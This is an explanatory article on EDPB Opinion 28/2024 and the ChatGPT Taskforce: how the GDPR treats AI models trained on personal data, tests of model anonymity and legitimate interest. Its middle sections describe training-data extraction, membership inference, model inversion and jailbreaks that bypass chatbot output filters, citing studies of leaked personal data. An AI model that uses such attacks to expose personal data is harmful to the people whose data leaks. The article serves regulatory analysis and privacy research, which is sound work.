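# EDPB Opinion 28/2024 on AI models and its relation to the ChatGPT Taskforce

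## From the ChatGPT Taskforce to the Irish request for an opinion

Opinion 28/2024 sets out how the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, applies to AI models whose training data includes information about people. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, adopted it on 17 December 2024 after Ireland's authority requested it in September. The Board had already taken a first step in May 2024, when its ChatGPT Taskforce, which coordinates national investigations of OpenAI's chatbot, published interim findings.

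Both documents rely on the GDPR's definition of personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", who is called the data subject. The definition is wide enough to include a forum post that someone could trace to its writer. Such a post remains personal data after publication, a point the Irish Data Protection Commission makes about scraped web pages in its *Request for an Opinion of the European Data Protection Board* (2024). Only anonymous information falls outside the GDPR.

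The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. It needs a legal basis for all processing, and Article 6(1) offers six, including consent, the needs of a contract and "legitimate interest". A controller that relies on legitimate interest does not need consent, but it must weigh its own interest against the rights of the people concerned. For "special categories" of data, such as data on health, religion or political opinion, the controller also needs an exception under Article 9(2). It must be able to prove to an authority that it meets these requirements.

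National supervisory authorities enforce the GDPR. Since a large company would otherwise face dozens of them, the "one-stop-shop" rule gives it a single lead authority for cross-border cases, in the country where it has its main EU establishment. For Meta, X and many other American technology companies, the lead authority is the Data Protection Commission (DPC) in Dublin. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, and every national regulator may pursue it separately.

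### A taskforce for one company

OpenAI was such a company when it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Italy's authority moved against the service in early 2023. In April the Board responded by setting up a taskforce "to foster cooperation and to exchange information on possible enforcement actions", according to a statement quoted by Reuters. A source at one national authority told Reuters that member states hoped to align their policies but that this would take time.

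The Board did not spell out the taskforce's mandate until 16 January 2024. The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) reproduces the mandate, which was to exchange information on dealings with OpenAI and on current enforcement, help authorities coordinate what they told the public, and "swiftly" draw up a list of issues that needed a common approach.

The Board voted 18 to 12 against extending the taskforce's mandate to other generative AI tools, according to the Business Post's *EU data regulators split on proposal to expand powers of ‘ChatGPT taskforce’*, which cited the Board's minutes. The vote most likely took place at the same January meeting, since the agenda published by the EDPB (2024) listed the taskforce's mandate and "work on generative AI" as one item. The taskforce could therefore look only at OpenAI, although other developers faced the same legal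 question. The Irish law firm Philip Lee pointed out that Meta, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral also cited legitimate interest for their training.

On 15 February 2024, OpenAI established OpenAI Ireland Limited, and the DPC became its lead authority. *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, by the Irish firm William Fry, explains that several national investigations from before that date remained open. The taskforce's report covers only the period from November 2022 to February 2024, so the situation it describes had already ended when it was published.

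### The interim report of May 2024

The authorities adopted the report on 23 May 2024, and the Board put it online the next day. The taskforce began by splitting ChatGPT's use of personal data into five stages: collecting training data, pre-processing it (filtering, for instance), training, handling prompts and output, and training again on the prompts. The split matters because an argument that justifies using the prompts of someone who chose to use ChatGPT may not justify using a 2015 blog post by someone who has no relationship with OpenAI.

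OpenAI relied on legitimate interest for web scraping. The taskforce neither approved this nor ruled it out. It restated the legal test and gave a "special role" to safeguards, which can shift the balance in the controller's favour. William Fry lists the examples: precise collection criteria, excluded categories of data, excluded sources such as public social media profiles, and steps to delete or anonymise personal data. GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* quotes the taskforce as saying that deletion or anonymisation should happen "before the training stage". OpenAI bears the burden of showing that the measures work.

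The taskforce had more difficulty with special categories of data. Article 9(2) has an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public", which a scraper would be likely to invoke. The taskforce said that public accessibility is not enough. In Philip Lee's summary, the controller has to establish that the person intended, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action", to open the data to the general public. But the taskforce also conceded that nobody can examine scraped data case by case at this scale. If a controller must establish each person's intention but cannot check each item, the exception is close to useless for bulk scraping, and the only practical option is to filter out sensitive data.

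Prompts were a simpler case than scraped data. OpenAI let users opt out of training, but the taskforce said the company must still tell them "clearly and demonstrably" that it may train on what they type. The duty to inform is looser for scraped data, because Article 14(5)(b) releases a controller from notifying people individually where that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The taskforce accepted that OpenAI might use this exception if it met all the conditions.

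The taskforce said that fairness means "controllers should not transfer the risks of the enterprise to data subjects". OpenAI could not use its terms to make users responsible for the personal data in their prompts, then argue that a user had broken the rules when those data appeared in someone else's chat. OpenAI had to plan for people entering personal data sooner or later.

The firmest criticism concerned accuracy, a GDPR principle in its own right. The taskforce accepted that the purpose of the processing is to train ChatGPT and not necessarily to supply correct facts. But users are likely to take the output as fact, including any information about real people, so OpenAI had to tell them that the text may be "biased or made up". The taskforce found that such warnings help to avoid misleading users but do not satisfy the accuracy principle. Silicon Republic reported this finding under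 the headline *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*.

The same difficulty also arose with data subjects' rights. The GDPR gives people a right to have errors about them corrected, but OpenAI steered them towards erasure where correction was not technically feasible. GRIP read this as an admission that people could stop ChatGPT from repeating a falsehood about them but could not have it corrected. The taskforce asked OpenAI to keep improving how people can exercise their rights.

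The taskforce's report carried little official weight. Its findings were "preliminary views" that did not prejudge any national investigation, according to the Board's announcement as republished in PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). William Fry called the report a starting framework and not formal guidance. The annex may have been more useful to companies than the findings, because it contains a five-page questionnaire from which a developer can see what a regulator is likely to ask.

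### Why Ireland asked

By the summer of 2024, the pressing cases were before the Irish DPC and involved companies other than OpenAI. Meta planned to train a model on its European users' Facebook and Instagram posts, again on the basis of legitimate interest, but paused after talks with the DPC. In July, without waiting for talks, X changed its privacy settings so that EU users had to opt out if they did not want their public posts used to train Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI (Euronews, 2024). The data at issue dated from 7 May to 1 August.

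On 8 August the DPC applied to the Irish High Court for an urgent order, using a power in Section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act for the first time. Ms Justice Reynolds agreed that the matter was urgent. She remarked that X had not introduced its safeguards until months after it began using the posts, and had not extended them to all users at once. X gave an undertaking to suspend the processing. On 4 September it agreed to keep to that undertaking permanently, and the court then struck out the case. The DPC got what it wanted from X, but no court ruled on whether X could have relied on legitimate interest.

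The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced its request to the Board that same day. In the DPC's *Data Protection Commission welcomes conclusion of proceedings* (2024), Commissioner Dale Sunderland hoped that an opinion would allow "proactive, effective and consistent" regulation across Europe and help with complaints against a range of companies. Adam Finlay of the law firm McCann FitzGerald noted that the DPC had never before used its power to request an opinion (*All I want for Christmas is an EDPB opinion*).

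The Irish Data Protection Commission gave a franker reason in the request itself. Individual authorities had already considered some of the key issues, it wrote, and "divergences exist" between them. The Board had reached no common position on which legal basis could support training, or on whether a model still processes personal data after training. This is awkward for a lead authority, because its decisions on Meta or X affect people in every member state and the other authorities concerned can object to them. The published text of the request, which is partly redacted, does not mention the taskforce.

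The DPC put four questions:

1. Does a finished model that has learned from personal data fall outside the definition of personal data "in all cases"? Whatever the answer, how can a controller demonstrate that its model processes none?
2. How should a controller that relies on legitimate interest to create or update a model show that this basis is appropriate, both for first-party data (collected from the data subjects themselves) and for third-party data (obtained elsewhere, for example by scraping)?
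3. How should it show the same for processing that takes place after training, within the model or a system built around it?
4. If a developer processed personal data unlawfully to build a model, what does that do to the lawfulness of using the model later, where it still processes personal data and where it does not?

The Board could easily answer no to the first question without deciding anything about a particular model, because a single model that reveals someone's data is enough to disprove "in all cases". The follow-up on proof is harder. The second question mentioned first-party data separately, which the DPC's cases required: the taskforce had designed its list of safeguards for scraping, whereas Meta and X wanted to use their own users' posts. The DPC also asked the Board to leave aside the EU's AI Act and other digital laws.

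### Adoption and legal force

The Board had only 14 weeks to adopt the opinion. Article 64 allows eight weeks once the file is complete, and the Chair added the six allowed for a complex subject. The file was complete on 13 September 2024, so the deadline was 20 December. During that time, the Board held an event for stakeholders, and the drafters met the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for the AI Act. According to the minutes in the EDPB's *99th Plenary meeting* (2025), the Chair thanked the office's head in early December for cooperation on the opinion that had "already started in practice".

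The EDPB voted on the opinion on 17 December, three days before the deadline. According to the minutes, published as the EDPB's *100th Plenary meeting* (2025), 26 EU members voted in favour, one voted against and one abstained. Two authorities from the wider European Economic Area also voted in favour. The minutes do not name the dissenter. Members were still editing the text that day, and added wording on the use of personal data to avoid bias and errors. Some wanted more practical examples of what data subjects can reasonably expect, while others thought the list was long enough. Members also amended the passage on a company that trains a model unlawfully and then deploys it itself, which is probably the situation that regulators of large developers will meet most often.

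An Article 64(2) opinion is addressed to supervisory authorities. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the Board describes the contents as general considerations and writes that authorities "should take utmost account" of them when they investigate. An authority can fine a company only for infringing the GDPR, not for departing from the opinion itself. But a developer can work out from the opinion what evidence a regulator will want to see, and the Board reminded controllers that they are responsible for demonstrating compliance in any event.

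Under Article 65(1)(c) GDPR, if an authority does not follow an opinion that the Board has issued under Article 64, any other authority concerned or the European Commission may refer the matter to the Board, which then adopts a binding decision on the individual case. No comparable procedure applies to the taskforce's preliminary views. It is less certain whether anyone would use this procedure over Opinion 28/2024. The Board left most answers to assessment "on a case-by-case basis", and it is hard to show that an authority has failed to follow an opinion that leaves the judgement to that authority.

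### What the opinion took from the taskforce, and what it left out

The taskforce looked at one product, ChatGPT, and covered most of the GDPR's main principles. The Board considered every model trained on personal data but answered only the Irish questions. The two documents therefore overlap less than one might expect, given that the same authorities wrote about the same technology seven months apart.

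The EDPB cites the taskforce in four footnotes to the opinion's pages on scope and general principles. Footnote 11 repeats the warning that data is not "manifestly made public" merely because anyone can read it online. Footnote 41 supports the advice to look at each stage of processing separately, and footnote 42 supports the definition of fairness. Footnote 46 concerns the exception from informing people individually, which the Board strictly limits to cases that fully meet the exception's conditions. The part on anonymity does not cite the taskforce, which is unsurprising because the DPC had told the Board that there was no harmonised position on the matter.

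The opinion's account of the principles omits accuracy, the one principle on which the taskforce had found OpenAI's measures insufficient. The Board covered the principles it considered significant for the opinion's purpose (accountability, lawfulness, fairness, transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation), along with data subjects' rights. It may have left out accuracy because Ireland had not asked about it. An authority handling a complaint about a chatbot that invents facts about a real person therefore has only the taskforce's preliminary view for guidance, and is not obliged to take utmost account of it.

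The Board also named five subjects that it would not analyse, but warned that they "may still play an important role". Three are duties or restrictions that apply alongside the need for a legal basis: the rules on automated decisions, data protection impact assessments for high-risk processing, and data protection by design. A fourth is compatibility of purposes, meaning whether a controller may reuse data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. This matters a good deal to, for example, a platform that wants to train a model on ten years of old posts.

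The fifth, special categories of data, is the largest gap. The EDPB recalled the EU Court of Justice's 2023 judgment in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, which held that if a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item, unless an exception applies. Almost any large web scrape seems likely to fit this description. A developer could therefore follow the opinion on legitimate interest and still breach Article 9, and the EDPB did not say how to avoid that.

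### From ChatGPT to AI enforcement

The Board later reversed its refusal to widen the taskforce. On 30 January 2025 Italy's authority ordered the Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek to limit their processing of Italian users' data, and other authorities were also looking into the service. The situation was much the same as in the spring of 2023, when Italy had issued an order over another foreign chatbot and several regulators were working in parallel.

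At the members' meeting on 11 February, one authority mentioned complaints from the campaign group NOYB about transfers of personal data to China. According to the minutes in the EDPB's *102nd Plenary meeting* (2025), the members decided to extend the taskforce's scope to AI enforcement and to use it to coordinate on DeepSeek. They also agreed to create a "quick response team" for urgent and sensitive matters, without limiting any authority's power to act alone. In the EDPB's announcement the next day (EDPB, 2025), its Chair, Anu Talus, said both groups would play a "crucial role" in coordinating the authorities' actions. Neither the minutes nor the announcement included a timetable for the enlarged taskforce or a commitment to another public report.

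## Judging whether an AI model is anonymous

Ireland's first question to the Board was whether a finished model can itself be personal data. If it is not, the GDPR does not govern the model itself, so its owner may store, copy or sell it without a legal basis, and nobody can demand to be erased from it. The GDPR still applies to the earlier training and to any personal data that users later type in. None of the ChatGPT Taskforce's five stages covered keeping the finished model, so the Board was addressing a new question.

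### Models built to output personal data

The EDPB first rules out anonymity for models designed to supply information about the people whose data they were trained on. Its examples are a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to mimic it, and any model designed to answer questions about a specific person with personal data from its training.

It is unclear where this group ends. Developers of general chatbots expect them to know who the French president is, and on a literal reading that might be enough to include these chatbots. The EDPB did not discuss the case, but it cites research on large language models throughout the rest of its analysis, which would make little sense if it had already excluded all of them.

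Most other models are built to draw conclusions about new people or situations. A bank, for example, trains a credit model on past borrowers to judge the next applicant. The EDPB still considers that personal data may remain "absorbed" in such a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers use the term memorisation when the parameters retain a piece of training data closely enough for someone to extract it. The EDPB uses the term regurgitation when a generative system's output directly relates to training data. Because personal data may remain in the parameters, the EDPB answered no to Ireland's first question and left authorities to assess each model separately.

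### The two-part test

An authority should accept a model as anonymous only if both of these likelihoods are insignificant "for any data subject":

1. that someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods;
2. that someone obtains such data by querying the model, intentionally or not.

Direct extraction of personal data from the model is mainly a risk from people who have the model file, while anyone with access to a chat window could obtain such data through queries. Accidental disclosure also counts, such as when a user asks for a sample business letter and the model fills in a real person's phone number from its training data. The EDPB also includes inaccurate personal data that the model has inferred statistically.

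"Insignificant" is a less strict standard than "impossible", but the EDPB set no numerical threshold for it. The likelihood depends on the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, a phrase from Recital 26 of the GDPR. Authorities should judge those means by objective factors, such as how unusual the training records are, how the developer trained and released the model, what other information an attacker could find, what that would cost, and what technology can do now and may soon do. They should consider what the controller and others could do, including people who were never supposed to have the model.

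A public model faces a stricter assessment because an unknown number of people can attack it with methods that nobody can list in advance, whereas a company knows roughly which employees can reach an internal model. The EDPB allows authorities to expect different levels of testing in the two cases. An authority might accept that a hospital's model on a locked server is anonymous on evidence that would not be enough if the hospital published the model online. The hospital would still have to consider the risk of a leak.

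### What the developer has to show

The EDPB lists evidence that authorities may examine, but warns that no item on the list is conclusive. They may check whether the developer had sensible criteria for selecting sources and left out inappropriate sites. They may also check whether it considered using anonymous or pseudonymised data, why it decided against this if it did, and whether it filtered out irrelevant personal data before training.

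Training methods come third. Regularisation discourages a model from fitting individual examples too closely. The EDPB gives more weight to privacy-preserving techniques and names differential privacy, in which a developer adds random noise during training so that the finished model would have come out almost the same without any one record. Formally, take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models. Training method M is differentially private if

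Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

where ε and δ are small numbers that the developer chooses. The smaller they are, the less anyone can learn about the record from the model. The guarantee covers one record at a time, though, and someone whose phone number appears in a thousand documents has a thousand records.

Few large developers can offer this evidence. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) cites smaller research models such as VaultGemma as proof that differentially private training is feasible, but says developers of mainstream models are unlikely to adopt it because it reduces accuracy, limits model size and makes training expensive.

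The last design measure is controlling outputs, for example with a filter that blocks phone numbers. This may make leaks through queries less likely, but it does not necessarily protect against someone who has the model file, so filters help little when a developer publishes its model for download. Ha and colleagues note that attackers have repeatedly bypassed filters even on hosted chatbots by using "jailbreaks", prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards.

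Audits come after the design and should establish that the developer built what it had planned. Tests against known attacks come next. In membership inference, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set, often from the model's unusual confidence on text it was trained on. If the model was trained on a clinic's patient files, a successful attack would reveal that someone was a patient there. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's responses to recover features of its training data, such as a recognisable face from a face-recognition model. The EDPB also names regurgitation, exfiltration, reconstruction of training data and the inference of personal attributes. It cautions that passing a test shows resistance only to the attack tested.

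All this has to be on paper. The EDPB would ideally see the developer's threat model, the web addresses of its sources, the advice of its data protection officer, the ratio of training data to parameters, and test reports that state who tested what, when and how. It also wants to see what the developer told the companies that deploy the model about remaining risks. (The same techniques matter again when a developer relies on legitimate interest.)

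If an authority cannot confirm from this material that the developer took effective measures, it may conclude, without first having to extract anyone's data itself, that the developer has breached its duty of accountability under Article 5(2). It should then consider compliance with the rest of the GDPR. A company that had assumed the law did not apply to its model may have made no arrangements for, say, requests for erasure.

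### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a developer puts 10,000 independent queries, representative of real use, to its chatbot and finds no leaks. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000.

For a popular service with 100 million queries a day, a leak rate of up to 3 in 10,000 could mean as many as 30,000 leaks a day. The real number may well be zero, but this test cannot show that. To bring the upper bound down to one leak a day, the developer would need about 300 million queries without a leak. Even those would cover only ordinary use, and an attacker's queries would be different.

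A second weakness of an average is that it can hide a high risk to a few people, whereas the EDPB's standard applies to any data subject. If a model trained on data about a million people reveals the home addresses of ten of them whenever anyone asks, the average risk is 1 in 100,000, but disclosure is certain for those ten. Real models do memorise unevenly. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that memorisation rises with model size and with repetition in the training data, and that some models have memorised certain books almost completely. So someone whose details appear on hundreds of web pages is probably at greater risk than someone whose details appear once.

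### What researchers have extracted

The papers the EDPB cited on language models date mostly from 2021 to 2024. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* recounts that researchers first extracted hundreds of verbatim passages from a model by querying it, and later extracted training data from commercial systems despite their safeguards. Studies published in 2026 measure personal data more carefully, and their results do not all agree.

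Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, searched the Pile, a large public training dataset, and confirmed by hand 483 genuine email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They then prompted each model in Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, with up to 80 tokens (word fragments) that preceded each item in the original document. The model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, while the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The larger model reproduced 19.63% of the email addresses but only 3.28% of the phone numbers written without a country code.

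The researchers had the model always choose the most likely next token, so the same prompt always produces the same answer. The prompt for a given person yields their data either every time or never. The 13.6% figure is therefore not the risk that each person in the sample ran.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, think such studies overstate the danger. They ran a similar test in 32 languages on the mGPT family, and the 13-billion-parameter model completed only 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. Most of the correct completions came from prompts that already contained much of the answer, such as the name of someone whose address follows the firstname.lastname pattern, or a fax number one or two digits different from the phone number. The success rate fell to nearly zero when the prompt had little overlap with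 the answer. With a lot of overlap, the model could even complete addresses that were not in its training data. Eight membership inference methods did little better than guessing.

This correction is valid, at least for email addresses that anyone could guess. But Luo and colleagues also asked the models for lists of email addresses or phone numbers without naming anyone, and the largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers. They call the leakage negligible because the true positive rate was below 0.3% and much of the output was generic, such as addresses beginning "info@". That may be a fair description of the model, but under a test that protects any data subject, an authority would still want to know whose phone numbers those were. The study also covers only query access, not direct extraction from the model file.

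*Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) checks whether phone number matches could be luck. It compares the models with a guesser who has the first six digits right and picks the last four at random. Across three open models, such a guesser would match a number in the reference set 4.1% to 6.9% of the time. The models' own match rates were 20.8% to 40.7%, excluding numbers already in the model's input.

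Ha and colleagues simply asked Llama 3.2, a newer open model from Meta, about 28 public figures, including federal judges. It gave a precise birthday for all of them, a consistent email address for 58% and a consistent home address for 54%. Consistent answers are not necessarily true. Revealing a judge's home address would also be more troubling than revealing a celebrity's birthday, which is often already in encyclopaedias.

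Ha and colleagues also propose that, at a person's request, the developer train the model on about ten invented examples until it gives a false birthday or address for that person. In their tests, attacks did not then recover the true one. This protects only those who ask, so it could not make a whole model anonymous. It also replaces accurate data about a real person with false data, which is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's accuracy principle.

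Pythia and mGPT are older and smaller than current commercial models, but researchers use them because their training data is public. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) explains that this matters because a model can produce a well-formed email address that never appeared in its training data, so only a match with the data counts as a verified leak. Larger models tend to memorise more, while better filtering of the data should reduce memorisation. Outsiders can hardly measure the combined effect in a closed model, which is a good reason for regulators to insist on the developer's own records.

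### Hamburg's argument that models store no personal data

In July 2024, five months before the opinion, the Hamburg data protection authority took the opposite position in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). It argued that a language model contains no personal data, so merely storing one is not processing personal data. In its view, people may demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the underlying model.

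Its main argument starts from the claim that a model does not store the name "Mia Müller", only tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller" and the statistical relations between them, which reflect patterns of language. The EU Court of Justice had treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because each points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one, and a token does not. On this view, how easily someone could attack the model is irrelevant, because what it stores does not "relate" to anyone.

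The EDPB rejects that step. Information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, and the EDPB considers this particularly true of AI models, where someone may recover the data by querying the model. The EDPB's argument is stronger. A single token reveals nothing about Mia Müller, but neither does a single byte of her photograph. Both the model and the photograph should be judged by what someone can get from the whole file. The Hamburg DPA objects that a model, unlike an encrypted file, has no key that restores all the training data. That is true, but a model fails the EDPB's test even if only one person's data can be recovered.

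The Hamburg DPA also argues that output may match training data by coincidence, but the phone-number baseline makes this hard to maintain as a general explanation. Its argument about effort is stronger. EU case law excludes means of identification that the law prohibits, and deliberately overcoming a developer's safeguards might be a crime in Germany. It also excludes means that take disproportionate time, cost and labour. A 2023 study had put the cost of an attack at 200 dollars, but the Hamburg DPA points out that this paid only for the queries, not for the researchers' expertise or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

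But most of that effort goes into proving that a match came from the training data. Researchers need that proof, but a stalker can test a phone number by calling it. Subramani and colleagues needed only the words that came before an address, and accidental leaks take no effort.

Other German authorities did not share Hamburg's view. Baden-Württemberg's regulator wrote in October 2024 that numerically coded data may identify a person and that providers must therefore assess what their systems output, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The federal authority, the BfDI (2025), said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. After Opinion 28/2024, the Hamburg DPA could still find a particular model anonymous, but it would have trouble defending a rule that all models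 are anonymous.

### What the Court and the draft guidelines change

In September 2025 the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on a related question in a case that did not involve AI, *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025). The EU's Single Resolution Board (SRB) had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank and passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told these people that Deloitte would receive their data.

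The Court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. It may be anonymous for a recipient who cannot identify the people it relates to. The SRB still had to inform people that Deloitte was a recipient, because that duty arises when the controller collects the data, and the SRB could identify them at that point.

For AI, this suggests that the same model could be personal data for its developer, which can check outputs against the training set, and anonymous for a customer with no realistic way of identifying anyone. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a draft adopted on 7 July 2026, applies the ruling this way by assessing anonymity separately for each relevant organisation or person. This could help the owner of an internal model, but it helps a developer that publishes its model much less. Data is personal for the purposes of a transfer if the recipient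 may well be able to identify people, and anyone can receive a published model. A cloud company that hosts a model on a developer's behalf has to assess anonymity from the developer's perspective.

The guidelines will replace the 2014 anonymisation guidance that authorities were to apply when the EDPB adopted the opinion. The EDPB took comments on them until 30 October 2026, so details may change. Of their three criteria, "No Inference" matters most for AI models. A model violates it if someone can use the model to infer something about an identifiable person, and the inference depends on that person's data, could affect their rights or interests, and does not follow from general knowledge.

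The EDPB suggests checking for such dependence by comparing two versions of the model, one trained with the person's records and one without. If both guess that Anna Schmidt's email address is anna.schmidt@ followed by her employer's domain, her records made no difference. The model does relate to her if only the version trained on her records can supply her mobile number. The same comparison underlies differential privacy, and it supports Luo and colleagues' decision to discount answers that a model could guess from the prompt. However, retraining a large model once for each person in its data is impractical. If a developer can neither trace the inference nor make the comparison, the EDPB would let it show instead that the answer could have come from general knowledge.

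Several passages weaken Hamburg's argument about effort. Authorities may normally assume that people obey the law, unless there is sufficient evidence of a concrete risk that someone will break it. A ban on extraction in a company's terms of use does not count as a legal prohibition. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper and faster, and recommends that organisations periodically reassess anonymity.

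Another passage helps developers. It gives the example of someone who uses a dataset to infer the salaries of a large organisation's employees and gets one right, but cannot tell which one. The EDPB does not treat this as identification. By the same reasoning, a model that mixed a few real phone numbers into thousands of invented ones might still count as anonymous. The EDPB does not say what share of the numbers would have to be real before a user could rely on them, and a model whose numbers are real 40% of the time is a much harder case than its example.

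## Testing legitimate interest for training and using a model

A developer needs a legal basis to train a model on personal data, even if the resulting model is anonymous. Anyone who uses a model that still contains personal data needs one too. Most developers choose legitimate interest. The EDPB tells authorities to check three conditions, all of which a developer must meet to rely on this basis. The EDPB does not rank the GDPR's legal bases, so a developer does not have to try consent first.

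A developer might scrape public forum pages to train a general assistant. If the pages contain 2 million personal identifiers, such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, and a filter removes 99% of them before training, 20,000 remain.

### A lawful and specific interest

The developer's interest must be lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's examples include developing a conversational agent to assist users, so the forum developer should meet this test. A company that collected the pages in case they became useful later probably would not.

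"Lawful" covers more than data protection. In a footnote, the EDPB mentions manipulative AI systems prohibited by the AI Act, advertising aimed at minors, and copyright infringement. Scraping that infringes copyright could therefore fail the legitimate interest test before anyone considers privacy. The EDPB does not explain how a data protection authority should decide a copyright dispute.

### Whether the developer needs the data

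Processing is necessary only if it serves the stated purpose and there is no less intrusive way to achieve it. If a model trained without personal data would achieve that purpose, the developer may not use personal data. Authorities should also pay particular attention to the amount of personal data processed.

Much depends on how good the alternative has to be. An assistant trained on half the forum pages might give slightly worse answers. The EDPB asks whether an alternative would achieve the purpose "just as effectively", which would probably let the developer keep all the pages. But a footnote quotes an Advocate General, an adviser to the EU Court of Justice, who thought an alternative need only "perform adequately". On that view, half the pages might be enough. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interest, finalised on 10 November 2026, keep the wording "just as effectively",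 which favours developers.

The forum developer's filter is evidence both for and against the developer. If the assistant works just as well without the 1.98 million identifiers that the filter caught, training never required them, and an authority can treat the filter as a minimum measure. The fact that the filter missed the other 20,000 does not make them necessary. The developer has to show that no reasonable alternative, such as a second filter or a narrower choice of forums, would have removed more. A second filter that caught 90% of those 20,000 would leave 2,000.

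The EDPB adds that the less intrusive options may differ between first-party and third-party data. It cites a 2024 judgment on a Dutch tennis federation that sold members' data to sponsors. The Court suggested that the federation could have told its members beforehand and asked for their consent. A social network could do the same before training on its users' posts, but a scraper usually cannot contact the people whose data it collects. A company with a closer relationship to the people concerned may therefore find it harder to show necessity.

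### Weighing the interest against people's rights

The balancing test sets the developer's interest against people's fundamental rights and their interest in controlling their own data. Benefits the model brings to those people, such as better access to healthcare or education, count in the developer's favour.

The EDPB gives financial and location data as examples of data that is very private without belonging to a special category. The context includes how much data the developer processes, whether it combines datasets, and whether children are among the people affected. Possible consequences range from identity theft to discrimination by an employer. The EDPB also thinks indiscriminate scraping could make people feel watched and censor themselves. Authorities should consider how likely each harm is, including whether the developer has taken steps against deepfakes, fraud and other misuse.

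People's reasonable expectations "play a key role". Authorities may look at the source website, its privacy settings, any relationship between the person and the developer, and whether the person knows the data is online. Mentioning AI training in a privacy policy does not by itself create a reasonable expectation. The EDPB recalls that in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* the Court found it "doubtful" that product improvement could override users' interests, given the scale of Meta's processing and that users could not reasonably expect it.

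For the forum developer, 20,000 identifiers are clearly better than 2 million, but the number is a poor measure of harm. The identifiers might be names on a gardening forum or the phone numbers of people seeking help with domestic violence. They might belong to 20,000 people, or to 200 people who each appear a hundred times. Someone who mentions their rare illness, unusual job and small village may still be identifiable after the filter has removed their name.

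The developer also needs evidence for the 99% figure. If it tested the filter on 1,000 identifiers and the filter caught 990, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 98.2% to 99.5%, so between 10,000 and 36,000 identifiers could remain. The filter could also average 99% by catching nearly every email address while missing many foreign names. Only leakage tests can show how many of the remaining identifiers the finished model would reveal.

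### Safeguards that go beyond the law

If the balance seems to go against the developer, it can add mitigating measures. But these count only if they go further than what the GDPR already demands. Some examples:

| Subject | What the GDPR already requires | What may count as a mitigating measure |
|---|---|---|
| Objection | A right to object on grounds relating to one's situation, which the company can refuse for compelling reasons | An opt-out before training, with no conditions |
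| Erasure | Erasure on the grounds in Article 17(1) | Erasure on request even when none of those grounds applies |
| Information | The notices in Articles 13 and 14 | Media campaigns, or details of all the datasets used |
| Timing | No fixed wait before training | A delay between collection and training, so that people can use their rights |

The EDPB also suggests masking personal data or replacing it with invented data, which may suit language models because they rarely need to learn real names. People could report that a model had repeated their data, so the developer could reproduce the problem and try to make the model "unlearn" the data.

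For scraping, the EDPB repeats the taskforce's advice to exclude sensitive categories of data and certain sources. It adds cut-off dates, opt-out lists that people can join before collection, and respect for robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website's owner wants crawlers to avoid. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, is firmer about the need for safeguards. According to its *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026), a controller that scrapes personal data "must implement additional measures".

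Whether a safeguard counts in a developer's favour in the balancing test depends on the case. The forum developer's filter cannot count if the necessity test already required it. Replacing the names the filter finds with invented ones might count, and so might a three-month delay with an unconditional opt-out. But most forum members will not know that the developer has their posts, so the opt-out will not help them.

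### Using the model

Deployment requires a separate assessment. Running a model may affect both people whose data was in the training set and people whose data the company processes during use, and the EDPB wants authorities to consider each group's risks separately. For example, a forum member may fear that the assistant will repeat an old post, while someone who asks it about debt may be more concerned about what the company does with the conversation.

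A user who knowingly gives an assistant personal details to get tailored answers can expect it to use them for that, but may not expect the company to use the conversation to improve the model for everyone. The EDPB tells authorities to consider this difference, and whether the company has a direct relationship with the user that makes the difference easy to explain.

Possible safeguards at this stage include output filters, watermarks on generated content, and faster erasure than the law requires. An output filter could stop the assistant from displaying some of the 20,000 identifiers, but it could not make collecting them necessary. The EDPB also encourages authorities to check whether the company has published its balancing test.

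### Meta's training and Ireland's supervision

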